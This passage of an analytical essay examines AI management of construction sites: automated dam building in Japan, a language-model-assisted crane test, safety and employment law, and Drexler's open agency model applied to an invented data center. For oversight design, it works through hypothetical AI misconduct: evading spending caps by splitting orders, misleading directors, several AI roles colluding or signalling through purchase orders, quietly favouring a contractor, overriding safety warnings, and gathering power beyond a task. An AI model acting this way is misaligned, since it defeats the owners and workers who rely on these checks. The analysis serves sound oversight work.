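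A4CSEL has effective control over the order of work on the dam, within limits that Kajima's staff set, but it owns nothing and signs nothing. The state pays for the dam, and the joint venture buys the cement and is responsible for the result. Better scheduling cannot remove every delay, because snow limits placing to about seven months a year, according to *Construction Example of Japan's Largest Trapezoidal CSG Dam* (Ohi, Ogura and Matsumoto, 2025).

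### What was planned at Yangqu

News reports credited a Chinese dam with far more automation than Naruse had. In 2022, the South China Morning Post's *China’s robot-built 3D-printed dam ready in 2 years* described a plan to build the 180-meter Yangqu dam, on the upper Yellow River in Qinghai, with "no human workers".

The plan came from a journal article by Liu Tianyun and colleagues at Tsinghua University. AI would slice a computer model of the dam into layers and assign machines to add them one at a time. Unmanned excavators would load trucks from a stockpile, the trucks would follow routes the AI had calculated, and bulldozers and pavers would spread the material. Rollers would then compact it while their sensors used ground vibrations to check the quality. People would still quarry the rock because Liu's team considered that work too complex for machines.

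Liu did not immediately answer the newspaper's questions about progress. There was probably little progress to report, because the builder, China's Fourth Hydropower Bureau, did not hold a ceremony for the first main concrete until September 27, 2022, according to the trade site Seetao. Four weeks before the ceremony, World Architecture's *China builds Yangqu dam hydropower plant by using Artificial Intelligence* (2022) presented the dam as the work of robots.

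The earlier work on the cofferdam, a temporary barrier that keeps the river out of the work area, sounds much more ordinary in the builder's description. Wang Xingyong, one of the builder's managers, told Seetao that the site was narrow, with many people and machines, and that his team had planned the roads in advance to keep traffic moving.

Driverless machines may still have done part of the later filling. Chinese engineers have used unmanned rollers on other dams, so that part of the plan was realistic. But neither the press reports nor the builder's announcements from 2022 give the number of driverless machines or the volume they placed. Naruse is therefore much better evidence of what engineers can automate than Yangqu, which shows only what they hoped to automate.

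A scientist in Nanjing who evaluates large infrastructure projects told the newspaper that the method can't print structures that combine different materials, such as reinforced concrete. Besides the rockfill dam, Yangqu needed a spillway and a powerhouse, which normally contain a great deal of reinforced concrete.

Japan's progress with concrete has also been gradual. At the Shin-Maruyama dam, the contractor Obayashi and its partners want to use a single room to control everything from crushing the stone to placing the concrete. In one trial, several machines followed an automatically generated plan without stoppages or delays, according to MLIT's *令和２年度 新丸山ダム本体建設第１期工事*. In *自律型コンクリート打設システムに挑戦したDX実証実験* (2026), Araki, a ministry employee, still described the project as a series of step-by-step trials.

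### A crane, a concrete block and a language model

The planning software at Naruse is a specialized optimizer. In October 2026, three engineers at the University of British Columbia reported a test that combined a general language model with a real crane (Xiao, Lin and Yang, 2026, *Large language model and reinforcement learning based autonomous construction and progress updates*). The crane lifted concrete blocks weighing 2,400 kilograms from its own flatbed onto a full-scale retaining wall.

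One program, trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), planned the block's path as a series of points in space. Another calculated how each joint of the crane had to move to reach the next point, and a conventional controller moved the joints. OpenAI's ChatGPT 5 analyzed camera images, estimated progress, wrote reports and judged whether people were too close, but it did not plan the path or steer the crane.

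Each lift took about four minutes, and about 29 of 35 succeeded. In the failures, the block ended up one to three centimeters off target, and a worker could have guided it into place. These misses would not have shown up in the progress measure, which is the share of the horizontal distance to the target that the block has covered. A block that starts ten meters away and stops three centimeters short counts as 99.7% complete.

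The test is good evidence that software can handle a repetitive lift with real equipment, but it covers a small part of running a site. Somebody else had decided to build the wall, bought the blocks and put them within reach. The software did not have to check whether the ground would support the crane, or find other work for a crew waiting on a late delivery.

Other researchers have given language models more of the planning, but only in simulation. In *Hybrid LLM-based Intelligent Framework for Robot Task Scheduling*, Saha, Das and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 write schedules for construction robots while a second model checked and corrected them. In one task, a robot had to build a nine-brick wall without running out of battery. The second model enforced rules such as precedence, which meant a robot couldn't start laying a brick until there had been time to fetch it.

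In the simulation, the planner receives a duration for every task, but on a building site those durations are often wrong. Izushi and Hamamoto consider this variation a major difference between construction and manufacturing, and A4CSEL reduces it by having machines repeat the same movements. An electrician pulling cable through a data center may need two hours or two days, depending on whether a duct is blocked. Newer models than GPT-4 would surely write better schedules, but somebody would still have to discover that the duct was blocked.

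### Four powers over a machine

"Control of the machines" can refer to four different powers, and a building manager needs only one of them.

| Power | Example | Who has it at Naruse | Does an AI manager need it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the task | Telling a roller which strip to compact next | Planning and control software, within conditions set by Kajima's staff | Yes, for agreed tasks in an agreed area |
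| Steering | Moving the blade, wheels or boom | Software for the automatic machines, remote operators for the excavators | No |
| Overriding a safety stop | Making a machine move although a protective system has halted it | Not reported, though machines can restart themselves when the path is clear | No |
| Reassigning the machine | Sending a bulldozer to another site, or refitting it for another job | Presumably Kajima and its partners | No, it can ask |

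A manager has to choose tasks because conditions change. If rain soaks the eastern half of the site, the rollers should move to the western half that afternoon. The manager doesn't need to steer the rollers, just as a human construction manager doesn't drive them. The trade contractor can keep the steering software, along with its normal responsibility for means and methods.

An AI manager would have a better argument for overriding safety stops. Suppose dust on a scanner halts the only crane, and 30 people wait for an hour. An override could save thousands of dollars and would usually be harmless. But the manager has a schedule to meet, which makes it a poor judge of whether the alarm is false. The owner can instead pay for a technician on site to clean the scanner and restart the crane.

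The experiment in British Columbia gave an AI part of this power through a feature that looks sensible. An image program raised a warning whenever it detected a person, and ChatGPT 5 could cancel the warning if it judged that the person was outside the construction zone or far enough from the crane. This avoids needless stops, but it lets a language model overrule a simpler safety device. The arrangement was reasonable for an experiment because a professional crane operator watched the lifts and could intervene at any time.

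Reassigning machines can easily be left to people because it is rarely urgent. If an AI manager has no use for a bulldozer for two weeks, it can recommend returning the machine to the rental company. The owner should also keep the list of permitted tasks specific, because an instruction to "move soil anywhere the manager requests" would let the AI use the bulldozer for almost anything the machine can do.

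### Site boundaries, stops and restarts

Three technical measures can enforce these limits without relying on the AI manager's good behavior.

A geofence is an electronic boundary. The machine compares its position with a stored map and stops before it crosses the line. The boundary has to allow for stopping distance, which is roughly *vt* + *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the speed, *t* the reaction time and *a* the braking rate. A truck traveling at 5 meters per second, with a one-second reaction time and braking at 2 meters per second squared, needs about 11 meters to stop. If a trench lies just outside the permitted area, the system must trigger the stop at least 11 meters before the trench, plus a margin for position errors.

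Those errors can be large where equipment blocks the satellite signal. Kajima had this problem where trucks park under the loading equipment, and developed another way to locate the trucks there. A geofence should therefore stop the machine when its position is uncertain. The AI manager also shouldn't be able to edit the map, or it could move the boundary. A crane needs limits on height and reach as well, since its load can cross a fence without its wheels moving.

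Builders can also keep people out of the machines' area. Machines controlled by T-iCraft, another Japanese system, loaded, hauled and spread fill with no one on board, in a work area that the contractor had clearly separated from the rest of the site (description published by JCMA, 2026). This works well for a large embankment but would be much harder inside a housing block where electricians, plumbers and plasterers use the same corridor.

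An independent stop circuit can halt a machine without going through the computer that plans its work. In a common design, the machine can move only while the circuit receives a continuous signal, so a cut wire or a lost radio link also stops it. The suitable kind of stop depends on the machine, because a truck can brake but a crane has to keep holding its load. In the Canadian experiment, the crane paused two to three seconds after a person appeared in the construction area, enough time for someone to walk three or four meters at normal speed. A separate sensor wired to the crane's controls could react faster, and would work even if the language model misread the image.

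Human restart means that a machine stays stopped until a person has checked the area and released it. Neither A4CSEL nor the Canadian crane requires this for every stop. A4CSEL's machines stop and restart automatically as people and obstacles come and go. The crane resumed once the cameras no longer showed anyone in the construction area, but a worker who has stepped behind a concrete block can be hidden from the cameras.

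Requiring a person to restart every machine would waste a lot of time, because automatic trucks often stop just to let each other pass. At Naruse, for instance, only one truck at a time may cross where routes intersect. A reasonable compromise would be to let trucks restart on their own after waiting for other trucks, but require a person to restart them after an emergency stop or after someone has entered the machines' area.

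Japanese law offered little guidance on such choices when A4CSEL's engineers wrote about them. Izushi and Hamamoto say that Kajima writes its own rules for its automated sites, and they want legislation that makes clear who is responsible after an accident. They report no accidents with the system at Naruse from 2020 to mid-2024, which is encouraging. But a contractor that profits from fast work has a conflict of interest when it writes the rules for when work must stop, so an owner would do well to have an outside safety engineer approve them.

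### How much power a fleet of machines gives an AI

A natural objection is that an AI controlling 30 driverless machines has direct physical power, whatever its contract permits. It could ignore an instruction to stop work or use the machines for its own purposes.

The usual machines are a poor basis for either. A vibrating roller does almost nothing except compact ground. To use it at another site, the AI would need a transport truck, fuel, a data connection and probably somebody to set up the positioning equipment. If the roller is rented, its owner can take it back. If each machine has its own stop circuit, a person on site can halt it even when the control room doesn't respond.

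This reply is fairly strong against the fear that an AI could use a construction fleet to gain lasting power elsewhere. It is weaker against harm on the site, where a bulldozer could break a gas pipe or kill someone within seconds. Its strength also depends on who can reach the controls. Kajima designed its control room in Odawara to run several sites at once, so a faulty AI or an intruder there could affect them all. That is a good reason to keep the stop circuits at each site.

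Technical progress is also making even specialized machines easier to redirect. A newsletter from the Kajima, Maeda, Takenaka Civil Engineering Joint Venture describes a 15-member team that came to Naruse to introduce A4CSEL. By 2023, after a short course, one employee of an earthworks contractor could supervise an automatic bulldozer and roller at a site near Sendai while directing four trucks with human drivers. Izushi and Hamamoto hope that manufacturers will sell machines that accept outside commands without modification. T-iCraft already coordinates unmanned machines from more than one company.

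General-purpose robots would weaken the reply much further. A robot with hands that can install cable trays could also load trucks, and reassigning it might take only new software. Such robots could also refuel and repair other machines, work that today's fleets need people for, and the problem would grow if they could build more robots. They could even get around a rule that a person must restart a stopped crane, because a robot could press the restart button.

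Owners could replace restart buttons with keys or personal codes that only people on site hold. They could also rent general-purpose robots with software for a single task and let the rental company decide whether to unlock other tasks. This software lock is less secure than the physical limits of a roller, because an AI that obtained the rental company's password could remove it from every robot at once. For compacting soil, at least, an owner has little reason to take that risk, because a roller does the job better.

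## Crews: AI scheduling and the direction of human workers

Rollers can compact a dam, but people still do most of the work inside a building. An AI manager would direct these workers mainly through the schedule, which sets where and when each crew works. Luna hired painters for one small shop, but crews on a data center compete for the same corridors, hoists and ceilings.

### How the software finds a sequence

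A scheduling program starts with a list of tasks, the time each should take, and the tasks that must finish before others can begin. The longest chain of dependent tasks, the critical path, sets the completion date. Newer programs also take crews, cranes, storage space and delivery dates as inputs, and look for sequences that fit all of them.

The order in which crews work through rooms can change how long a job takes. For example, two rooms might need pipes and then cables, with one crew for each trade. The east room needs two days of pipework and six of cabling, and the west room needs five and three. If the pipefitters start in the east room, both rooms are finished after 11 days. If they start in the west room, the electricians have nothing to do for the first five days, and the same work takes 14 days.

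A planner could shorten the total to 10 days by hiring a second crew of electricians. Letting the electricians into the east room a day before the pipefitters leave also gives 10 days, without the extra wages, but the electricians may spend that day working underneath people who are welding. A program that minimizes time and cost will choose the overlap unless somebody has entered a rule against it.

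A crew can work through 20 rooms in about 2.4 quintillion different orders, so scheduling programs search for good sequences without trying them all. They typically give the planner several to choose from.

The result also depends on whether the software reads current documents. Samsami (2026), in *From Chatbots to Coordinated Agents*, tested a document-search tool on an invented set of bridge specifications with six amendments. When the tool searched only the original documents, it got every question about an amended section wrong. Adding the amendments raised its score on those questions to 50%, and ranking newer text above older text raised it to 100%. But the ranking change also cut accuracy on distractor questions from 87.5% to 62.5%. The test had only 24 questions, so the percentages are rough. If an amendment lengthened a slab's curing time from 7 to 14 days, a scheduler using the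 original specification could send a crane onto the slab a week early.

### Suffolk's sites and its paper with MIT

Suffolk, a large American contractor, is one of the firms using AI in live schedules. In June 2026 it launched a program called Jobsite of the Future, which places AI engineers with its project teams. Mann Publications' *Agents of Tech* (2026) reports that these engineers sit in on schedule updates and drawing reviews, and that voice-enabled scheduling has cut updates from several days to a few hours. A Suffolk job advertisement, *AI Catalyst for Construction Projects*, pairs the on-site AI specialist with the project manager or the superintendent, who runs the site from day to day. The specialist's tasks include setting up agents for short-term planning, progress updates and materials tracking.

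The superintendent can presumably reject any sequence these tools propose. The share of proposals that superintendents reject would be more informative than the hours saved. A rate near zero could mean that the proposals are good or that nobody reads them closely, and Suffolk would have to recheck a sample of accepted proposals to find out. The time saving is the company's own claim and concerns updates to the schedule, so it doesn't show whether projects finish on time.

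Suffolk is also helping ALICE Technologies, a scheduling software company, develop an AI agent, according to *Agents of Change* (Thompson, 2026), a post on ALICE's blog. So Suffolk has a stake in the conclusions of *Construction in the age of AI*, which it published with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in September 2026. By the paper's calculations, AI can cut project costs by 17–20% and schedules by 22–25%.

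These savings come from applying six measures together, according to *Suffolk, MIT detail where AI can shave costs and schedules in construction* (Thibault, 2026). The measures cover design automation, offsite manufacturing, permitting, scheduling, skilled labor and subcontracting, and supply chains (Quirke, 2026, *The six construction domains ripest for AI improvement*). The totals therefore don't separate out the savings from better scheduling. Some of the benefit of offsite manufacturing would come from working in a factory, with or without AI. The figures are best read as estimates of potential savings by a company that hopes to achieve them.

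### What contractors report about staff and oversight

*AI reshapes construction teams more often than it cuts jobs* (Loria, 2026) reports on a survey by the consultancy Berkeley Research Group (BRG). Among North American respondents, 46% had changed team structures because of AI and 38% had retrained employees. Only 11% had reduced headcount, while 18% had added staff in certain areas. More than two-thirds had invested at least $250,000 in AI over two years, but only 15% had fully integrated it. BRG's own announcement, *Construction Firms Are Investing Millions in AI* (2026), says the return on this investment "remains unclear". Because companies described their own behavior, the survey is better evidence about staffing than about productivity.

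BRG also found that construction lagged other industries on policies for human oversight of AI. Similarly, in another consultancy's survey, Grant Thornton's *Construction & real estate insights* (2026), 79% of boards had approved AI investments, while 40% had established governance policies. A written policy doesn't prove that anyone checks the software's output, so actual oversight could be weaker than these numbers suggest.

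In *Not being used to reduce labour* (Quirke, 2026), Kenny Ingram, an executive at the software company IFS, said he had seen no real evidence of companies using AI to reduce labor. He said one very large contractor had tried to automate procurement with AI agents and ended up recruiting procurement staff for its sites. This is a single anecdote about an unnamed company, but Ingram sells software to the industry and had little reason to invent a failure.

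### Who answers for the sequence

Safety law tends to place duties on whoever controls the work, because that party can most easily prevent accidents. An electrician may not know that welding will start overhead at noon, but the person who sets the schedule can easily move the welding to another day.

The American Institute of Architects' standard conditions put the contractor in charge of means and methods, including the sequence of its own work. If the contract prescribes a particular method, the contractor still has to judge whether that method is safe. An AI adviser can therefore decide which trade enters a room first and leave the trade contractor to decide how its crew works inside. This division is harder to maintain if the AI plans by the hour, because an instruction to pull the cable from the north end between nine and eleven is a decision about means and methods.

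The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) can penalize a "controlling employer" for hazards to another company's workers. A controlling employer has general supervisory authority over a site, including the power to correct violations or make others correct them. That authority can come from a contract or from what the employer does in practice. The controlling employer must take reasonable care to prevent and detect violations but need not inspect as often as the crew's own employer.

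OSHA's 1999 policy on sites with several employers includes an example that fits an AI scheduler well. A construction manager sets the schedule and sequence of work but has no authority over safety under its contract. A subcontractor asks to start later, after another firm has installed guardrails. OSHA still treats the manager as a controlling employer, because the manager's decision determines whether the subcontractor's workers could fall.

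If an AI answered that request, the responsibility would most likely stay with the company that holds the manager's contract and uses the software. An owner that ran the AI itself and let it set the sequence for every trade might also become a controlling employer. The software's developer probably wouldn't unless it also supervised the site, but an injured worker might still sue the developer over a defective product.

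In Great Britain, a client whose project involves more than one contractor must appoint a principal contractor in writing. A business client that fails to do so takes on the principal contractor's duties itself. The principal contractor must plan, manage and monitor the construction phase, and must consider safety when deciding which jobs happen at the same time and how long each should take. The regulations' definition of a contractor includes businesses that only manage construction work. A company that sold management by AI would probably qualify, and would then have to show that it had the skills and organization for the role.

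If scheduling software put pipefitters and electricians in the same room and welding sparks burned an electrician, OSHA could, in the United States, cite the pipefitting firm for creating the hazard, the electrical firm for exposing its worker, and the construction manager for allowing the overlap. But none of them may have known why the software put both crews there. A company responsible for the crews' safety needs the right to reject a work sequence, and enough notice to do so before the crews arrive.

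### Rules on allocating work and dismissing people

European Union law goes beyond safety duties and regulates some of the software itself. The AI Act classes a system as high risk if an employer uses it to decide on promotion or dismissal, to evaluate workers' performance, or to allocate tasks according to individual behavior or traits. Samsami's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) on Construction Projects* explains that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the main obligations for such systems to December 2, 2027. From that date, employers must tell workers before using such a system and assign people with the necessary training and authority to oversee it.

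A scheduler probably falls into this category if it picks a particular electrician because she works faster, but probably not if it assigns whichever electrical crew is free. Samsami points out that a system that builds profiles of individuals can't qualify for the exemptions. The paper also puts the scoring of subcontractors in this category, which seems right for a self-employed tiler but doubtful for a firm with 80 employees, since the provision is about people.

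The act's ban on inferring workers' emotions has applied since February 2, 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The ban exempts medical and safety uses, but it is unsettled whether the exemption covers software that detects tiredness from a crane operator's face.

Some laws limit AI's role in dismissing workers or require employers to disclose it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, protects people, with some exceptions, from having software alone make decisions that seriously affect them. The Platform Work Directive, which member states had to put into national law by December 2, 2026, requires a human to decide whether to suspend or terminate a platform worker. It would cover many apps that supply day laborers to building sites, but usually not an ordinary contractor with its own employees. In the United States, Illinois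 has required employers since January 2026 to notify employees when they use AI in decisions such as discipline and discharge.

An AI manager does not need the power to dismiss anyone. It can report that a crew is four days behind and let the crew's employer decide what to do. But an AI scheduler can have much the same effect as a dismissal by giving a worker no shifts. The Platform Work Directive partly addresses this by requiring humans to make dismissal decisions and any others that cause the worker equivalent harm. Employers the directive does not cover could have a person review every case in which a worker's hours fall sharply.

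### One platform, five agents

Construction companies often buy several AI functions in one package. Samsami examines a hypothetical contractor that repairs a highway bridge with five AI agents from one supplier, and finds that the law treats the agents differently.

| Agent | Legal position |
|---|---|
| Checks work against the specifications | Transparency duties under the AI Act |
| Rates the condition of the bridge | Outside the AI Act's high-risk category, but US rules require a qualified team leader at the bridge |
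| Allocates crews and scores subcontractors | High risk |
| Monitors safety on site | High risk, and possibly prohibited where it infers fatigue |
| Forecasts schedule and cost | No obligation under any law in the analysis |

The count of five is a little high, because the analysis applies both European and American law to the same bridge. Under EU law alone, no specific duties would apply to the agent that rates the bridge or the agent that forecasts the schedule. A contractor that gave the whole package a single classification would still get most of it wrong.

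The unregulated forecasting agent may affect crews as much as the regulated agent that allocates them. If the forecasting agent wrongly reports that the pipefitters have finished in the west room, the allocating agent will send electricians there. Samsami notes that systems of several agents often fail at such handovers, where each agent may have a competent person in charge but nobody is watching the connection. The paper recommends giving each connection its own owner.

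Both legal systems rely heavily on people to review what the software produces. Samsami doubts that this review works without enough time and staff, citing four decades of research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without checking it. The bias is stronger when checking takes effort. Samsami proposes stating review capacity as a number and comparing it with the volume of output.

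A superintendent can fall behind an AI scheduler just as an engineer can fall behind 600 reissued drawings. If the AI proposes 300 changes a week and the superintendent has five hours to review them, at five minutes each, he or she will check only 60. The company could add reviewers, slow the AI down, or let small changes through unread and save the superintendent's time for those that put two trades in the same space. The last option is the cheapest, but the company should sort the changes by a fixed rule, because an AI that sorted its own proposals could decide which ones a person saw.

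A superintendent who has enough time to review the AI's proposals may still not review them carefully. The company could plant a few errors in the proposals each month, such as a crew booked beside an unguarded shaft, and count how many the superintendent catches. It would need a reliable way to withdraw any that the superintendent misses.

### A week without the AI

An AI that may only advise has no delegated authority, but it can still have effective control if nobody can run the site without it. One test is to suppose the AI goes offline without warning. The site should be able to continue safely for a week, and somebody there should be able to explain the AI's plan and replace it.

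Contractors could probably keep working without their current AI tools. Suffolk's superintendents ran sites before the company added AI engineers, and without the software their schedule updates would take days again. Construction Dive's *Trendline on Artificial Intelligence* describes a superintendent who asked a chatbot from the contractor Turner whether a vertical shaft counted as a confined space that requires a permit. The chatbot produced a flow chart, a checklist and references to company policy. The superintendent could have found this information without it, but more slowly. BRG found that few firms have cut staff, which also suggests that most still employ people who could take over, although retraining and new team structures may gradually leave fewer people able to do so.

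An AI might revise a site's plan every hour and send it to 40 foremen's phones. If it stopped sending updates, the crews would follow the last plan on the first day. By the second day a delivery would be late and the foremen would start negotiating among themselves, which experienced foremen do well enough. The greater danger is missing information about hazards, such as which cables are live, which floor openings have no guardrail, and which slab is still too weak to carry a load. If only the AI kept track of these, work would have to stop until people had inspected the site.

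Stopping work is expensive but usually safe, except in the middle of a concrete pour or while pumps are keeping groundwater out of an excavation. An owner who switched off the AI because of doubts about its advice might switch it back on within days to get 400 people working again. The AI would then have considerable power, even though it has never signed an order. A hazard board that people update by hand every day would remove much of this dependence for very little money.

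Good scheduling software can explain its plan by showing which dependency, crew or delivery holds up each task. In the two-room example, the electricians wait because the pipes aren't finished. Sometimes the software chooses a sequence only because it scored slightly better than thousands of others. That is acceptable, because a planner could then choose another sequence and lose very little.

Making a replacement plan depends more on current data than on the old plan. MarketScale's *Construction's AI fight moves to data* reports that software suppliers are competing over whether they may use customers' data to train AI agents. The contract should guarantee the owner a copy of the project records that is updated daily, includes the crews' actual working speeds, and is in a format other software can read.

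The owner can also rehearse working without the AI by switching it off for a planned week and having a human planner run the site. A cheaper option is to have the planner schedule one floor by hand every week. A rehearsal during the foundation work would reveal little about the crowded final months, so the owner would need to repeat it later.

Many sites would also struggle if their human superintendent were away for a week, but the superintendent has usually walked the site with a deputy and can often answer the phone. If the superintendent never returns, the contractor can hire another who knows the trade.

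The test measures how much a site depends on an AI, which is only part of the AI's influence. An AI adviser could favor one electrical contractor for months by giving it empty floors and sending its rival to floors where plumbers were still working. Each decision might have a sensible explanation, and the site might still get through a week without the AI easily. The owner would have to compare how many days each contractor spent waiting, probably over several months, to notice the pattern.

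## A data center built by separate AI and human roles

If one AI plans the work, ranks the bids and reports on progress, the owner will struggle to notice any bias because all the information comes from that system. In *The Open Agency Model*, Eric Drexler proposes dividing such jobs among several AI systems and leaving the main choices to people. He calls this arrangement an open agency and says it suits tasks like building a factory.

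### Planners, critics and people who choose

Drexler's *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) divides the work into four roles. Several AI models compete to propose plans and criticize them. People choose a plan, with advice from other AI systems that look for problems. Specialized systems carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor the results and report to people, who can revise the plan.

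Drexler contrasts this with a single agent that makes its own plans, possibly in secret, and carries them out itself. He accepts that one agent is fine for driving a car, where one driver makes many fast decisions, but a factory needs many skills over a long period. He argues that merging its planning, management and auditing into one opaque process would be expensive and would not really make anything simpler.

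Owners, construction managers and lenders already divide a project in a similar way, so a builder would have to change less to adopt the proposal than a software company might. The new part is that AI systems would fill many of the roles and check each other.

### Why a limited task might not reward power

Drexler also argues that AI systems in these roles would have little reason to gather money, machines or influence beyond the job. Most of the argument appears in Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, and it has five steps:

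1. Intelligence does not determine goals. A system of any ability can work on almost any goal, including a small one that ends on a set date.
2. Large projects break down into tasks with limited ends and limited means. Even drawing up a vast plan is "a bounded, episodic task", as *The Platform*, one of his later posts, puts it, because the planner's job ends when it delivers the plan.
3. If the score for a task counts resources as a cost, a system that gets better at the task will use fewer of them.
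4. Effects outside the task, or after it ends, add nothing to the score, so the system has no reason to pursue them.
5. A group of systems with such tasks need not behave like one agent with a goal of its own.

Drexler's later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, condenses 27 articles into one argument. He had Anthropic's Claude summarize the core ideas and then edited the result. Drexler accepts that a system with an unlimited goal would tend to gather resources and protect itself, but maintains that developers can get very capable AI without building such a system. He adds that a model need not have a drive to survive, because developers select models that do tasks well, whereas evolution favored organisms that survived.

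The argument depends mostly on the step about resource costs, and that step depends on what the score includes. Suppose a purchasing system must get 200 cable trays to the site by March 1, and its score includes the price but not the inconvenience to suppliers. It could reserve trays from four manufacturers and cancel three of the orders at the last minute. A larger budget, priority at the loading dock and authority to pay for overtime would also make an on-time delivery more likely. A commenter on Drexler's post saw "immense optimization pressure for getting a larger budget" in an open agency. Limiting the task therefore reduces how much power is useful, but some extra power usually still helps.

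Another commenter on *The Open Agency Model* asked what would prevent developers from giving a single agent the same time and budget limits. Nothing seems to prevent this, but separate roles are still useful because they give people several sources of information and several points at which to stop the work.

The *Framework* also cites Berkeley researchers who observed in 2024 that the best AI results increasingly come from systems with several components. Their observation is fair evidence that an open agency would be practical, but it offers little evidence of whether the components would stay within their tasks.

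### A $400 million illustration

The data center in this example and all its figures are invented. It costs $400 million and takes 24 months, or about 104 weeks, to build.

Three planning models from different developers receive the same brief. One proposes building everything on site, another using factory-built electrical rooms, and the third opening half of the building early. Other models then criticize the plans. One points out that only one manufacturer has quoted for the electrical rooms, and another that an early opening would put servers next to crews still cutting concrete. The directors choose the factory-built rooms, on condition that a second manufacturer can also supply them.

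That condition matters because picking from a menu of plans gives people less control than it seems to. A choice among three plans supplies about 1.6 bits of information. A commenter on *The Open Agency Model* calculated that a choice among four billion plans would supply only four bytes, while the plan for an advanced task would run to thousands of bytes, so the models would determine the rest. The commenter recommended giving feedback on successive drafts instead. Drexler's 2019 description of AI design work includes such feedback, since people and software refine the objectives together before settling on a design.

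People sign 40 work packages worth $340 million in total, or 85% of the budget. The packages average $8.5 million, and fewer than two need signing each month, so the directors have time to read the bids. An AI purchasing system places 3,000 smaller orders for things like temporary lighting, scaffolding and pipe fittings, which average $20,000 and total $60 million.

The AI places about 29 orders a week, worth $577,000 in total. Purchases bunch together when several trades start at once, so the company sets the weekly cap higher, at $1.5 million. If the purchasing system goes wrong, it can commit at most 0.375% of the budget in a week without a person's approval. Spending the full cap every week for 104 weeks would come to $156 million, so the company also needs a $60 million limit for the whole project and somebody who looks at the orders every week.

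| Power | Who holds it | What AI systems do |
|---|---|---|
| Title to the land, building and equipment | The project company, under human directors | Keep the records |
| Permit signatures | Licensed engineers and architects for the designs, a company officer for the applications | Draft the documents |
| Large orders | Two directors, who sign all 40 packages | Compare the bids and criticize the comparisons |
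| Small orders | The AI purchasing system, within the weekly and total limits | Choose the supplier and place the order |
| Payment | The company's accounts staff | Match each invoice with an order and a delivery, using a system separate from the purchasing one |
| Machine stops | Anyone on site can stop a machine, and the safety supervisor restarts it after an emergency | Stop machines, but never restart them after an emergency |
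| Plan changes | The construction director, for anything that alters a price, a permit or the opening date | Rearrange work within the agreed dates |

The company has to write these limits into its contracts and bank instructions, because suppliers can often rely on authority that a manager only appears to have.

Human decisions also take time. If 10 of them each delay completion by two days, the project finishes 20 days late. At $200,000 a day in interest, site costs and lost rent, that delay costs $4 million, or 1% of the budget. The directors earn that back if their judgment prevents a single mistake that would have caused a 20-day delay.

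The result depends heavily on how quickly the directors answer. Waiting for them to sign off on work that isn't urgent costs almost nothing, but if each of the 10 decisions held up the building for two weeks, the cost would rise to $28 million, or 7% of the budget. The company would then have a strong reason to let the AI decide more.

### If approvals become routine

Suppose the directors start accepting the top-ranked bid for every package without reading the others. They still sign for the $340 million, but the AI systems now determine who receives it, as well as who receives the $60 million that the purchasing system spends. The weekly cap doesn't limit the $340 million, because the directors place those orders.

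Drexler suggests training an AI adviser to give advice that works well if people follow it, without rewarding the adviser for getting them to follow it. This would at least make the advice more honest. For example, a plan might save $10 million if accepted, and the directors might have a 50% chance of accepting it. If the adviser is scored on actual savings, its expected score is $5 million, and it can raise that to $9 million with a misleading summary that lifts the chance of acceptance to 90%. If it is scored on what the plan would save once accepted, its expected score is $10 million whatever the chance of acceptance, so it gains nothing by misleading the directors.

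The arithmetic is sound, but the method is hard to apply. Nobody can observe the savings from a plan the directors rejected, so the company has to estimate them, possibly with another AI model. Drexler himself warns that developers who compete for customers may sell appealing but harmful advice.

Honest advice also doesn't help if the directors would accept bad advice just as readily. The company could pick a few packages at random and show the directors the bids without the AI's ranking. If they can't explain their choices on those packages, they are probably just accepting the AI's ranking on the others.

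### If the AI splits its orders

Suppose the directors read everything, but the purchasing system splits one of the $8.5 million packages into 425 orders of $20,000 and buys it itself. Its normal purchases leave about $923,000 a week under the cap, so it could buy the whole package in just over nine weeks. Each order would look ordinary, and the system would not reach the $60 million limit until later in the project.

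The cap in this case only gives people time to notice. The clearest sign would be a rise in orders from 29 a week to about 75. A separate system that grouped the orders by work package could probably alert them within a week or two, when the company had committed $1 million or $2 million of the $8.5 million.

A single small order can also settle a large decision. If the purchasing system spends $20,000 on custom brackets that fit only one manufacturer's cooling units, the directors may later find that every other manufacturer's bid includes the cost of new brackets and a delay. Adding up the orders would not reveal this. The company could have one of the critics check which later choices each order rules out.

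### If one model fills every role

Drexler describes the open agency as a set of roles and says large, very capable models could fill any or all of them. *Role Architectures*, a follow-up, says language models "can readily play diverse roles". A company could therefore use copies of one model as planner, critic, purchaser and payment checker, which would be cheaper and easier to set up than using a different model for each role.

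Those copies would provide much weaker checks. Suppose a critic misses one type of design error 10% of the time. Two critics with unrelated weaknesses would both miss it only 1% of the time, but two copies of one model may well miss it in the same cases, which would leave the rate near 10%. A copy of the planner may also miss the planner's mistakes.

The company should therefore count the copies as one opinion and use different developers' models for planning, criticism and payment checks. These models may still share some weaknesses because developers train them on much of the same public text, so the company would also need its engineers' own calculations.

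### Whether the roles would collude

AI systems that check one another could also collude against the people they work for. In the example, the purchasing system might favor a supplier that charges inflated prices, while the critic calls the prices fair and the payment checker approves the invoices.

According to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, such collusion is easier when a few similar systems communicate freely, deal with each other repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder when many different systems have few channels between them and make one-time decisions, and when a single defector can ruin the scheme. Drexler argues that good engineering tends to produce the conditions that hinder collusion anyway, because a company that wants reliable answers will use varied critics and limit unnecessary connections.

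A construction project is a harder case than the one Drexler analyzes. He wrote the list for systems that answer questions, and he recommends fixed models that keep no memory of earlier questions. The purchasing system and the payment checker would deal with each other about 3,000 times in two years, so each would have many chances to learn how the other reacts. The company could reset the payment checker before every invoice and give it only the order, the delivery record and a photograph of the goods. It could not reset the scheduler, which has to remember what happened on site last week.

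A single honest critic can expose a scheme only if its warning reaches a person. If the scheduler summarizes the critics' reports for the directors, it could easily leave out a warning, so the critics should write to the directors separately.

Drexler's reply on collusion rests on elementary game theory and a comparison with auditors and competing firms, not on experiments with AI systems. It is a good answer to the claim that advanced AI systems will inevitably collude, but it doesn't establish his own claim that collusion "can readily be avoided". Systems that all stood to gain from cooperating would have a reason to look for ways around the obstacles, and more capable systems would be better at finding them. They might, for instance, signal to each other through the wording of purchase orders.

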